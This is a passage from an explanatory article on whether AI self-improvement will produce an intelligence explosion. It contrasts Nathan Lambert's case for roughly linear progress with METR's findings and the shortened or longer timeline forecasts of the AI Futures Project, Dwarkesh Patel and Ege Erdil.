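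In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, March 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that an intelligence explosion requires AI to keep improving itself, each improvement to lead to a larger one, and the process to lose no efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three. In Lambert's view, adding agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste, so progress should be closer to linear than exponential.

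One obstacle to automating research is that AI systems are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model can score better on a test without being more useful to its users. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially in achieving it without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent that quickly reaches most of the possible performance may therefore have done only a small part of the work.

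The results from Epoch AI and the study of unpublished papers support Lambert's point about narrow tasks. METR's finding about the pace of progress is harder to reconcile with linear progress. The capabilities index is roughly logarithmic, so even a steady rise in its score means exponential growth in capabilities, and at Anthropic the rise has become steeper. According to Lorica, METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the index consists largely of tests with clear answers, where Lambert would expect AI to do well, and Lambert had predicted a year or more of rapid progress anyway. Whether progress slows in 2027 would be a better test of the argument than anything measured so far.

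### Forecasts from the same evidence

METR's assessment changed some forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, says AI reaches the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect this in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Before the assessment, the most bullish of them gave it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

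The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast in November. Earlier in the year, he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers first and then, by 2030, the best experts in every field. A major reason is how quickly AI has recently advanced in mathematics.

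Ege Erdil, one of the economists who estimated r for chess programs and other software, expects a much longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029.

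The forecasts differ so much largely because Patel's depends on AI research being automated in the same way as mathematics. A proof needs no experiments and a computer can check it, so a system can practise on millions of problems and learn from every result. The same is true of much AI research, such as making code faster or lowering a model's error rate. But researchers also have to decide which experiments should get scarce chips, and it can take months to find out whether they chose well. Patel's forecast is plausible if AI can learn this kind of judgement from tasks with quick, clear answers. If AI has to learn it from slow and expensive experience, people will set the pace of research for much longer, even after the rest of the work is automated, as Erdil's median implies. METR's request for new evaluations was a small test of this, and no model has passed it so far.
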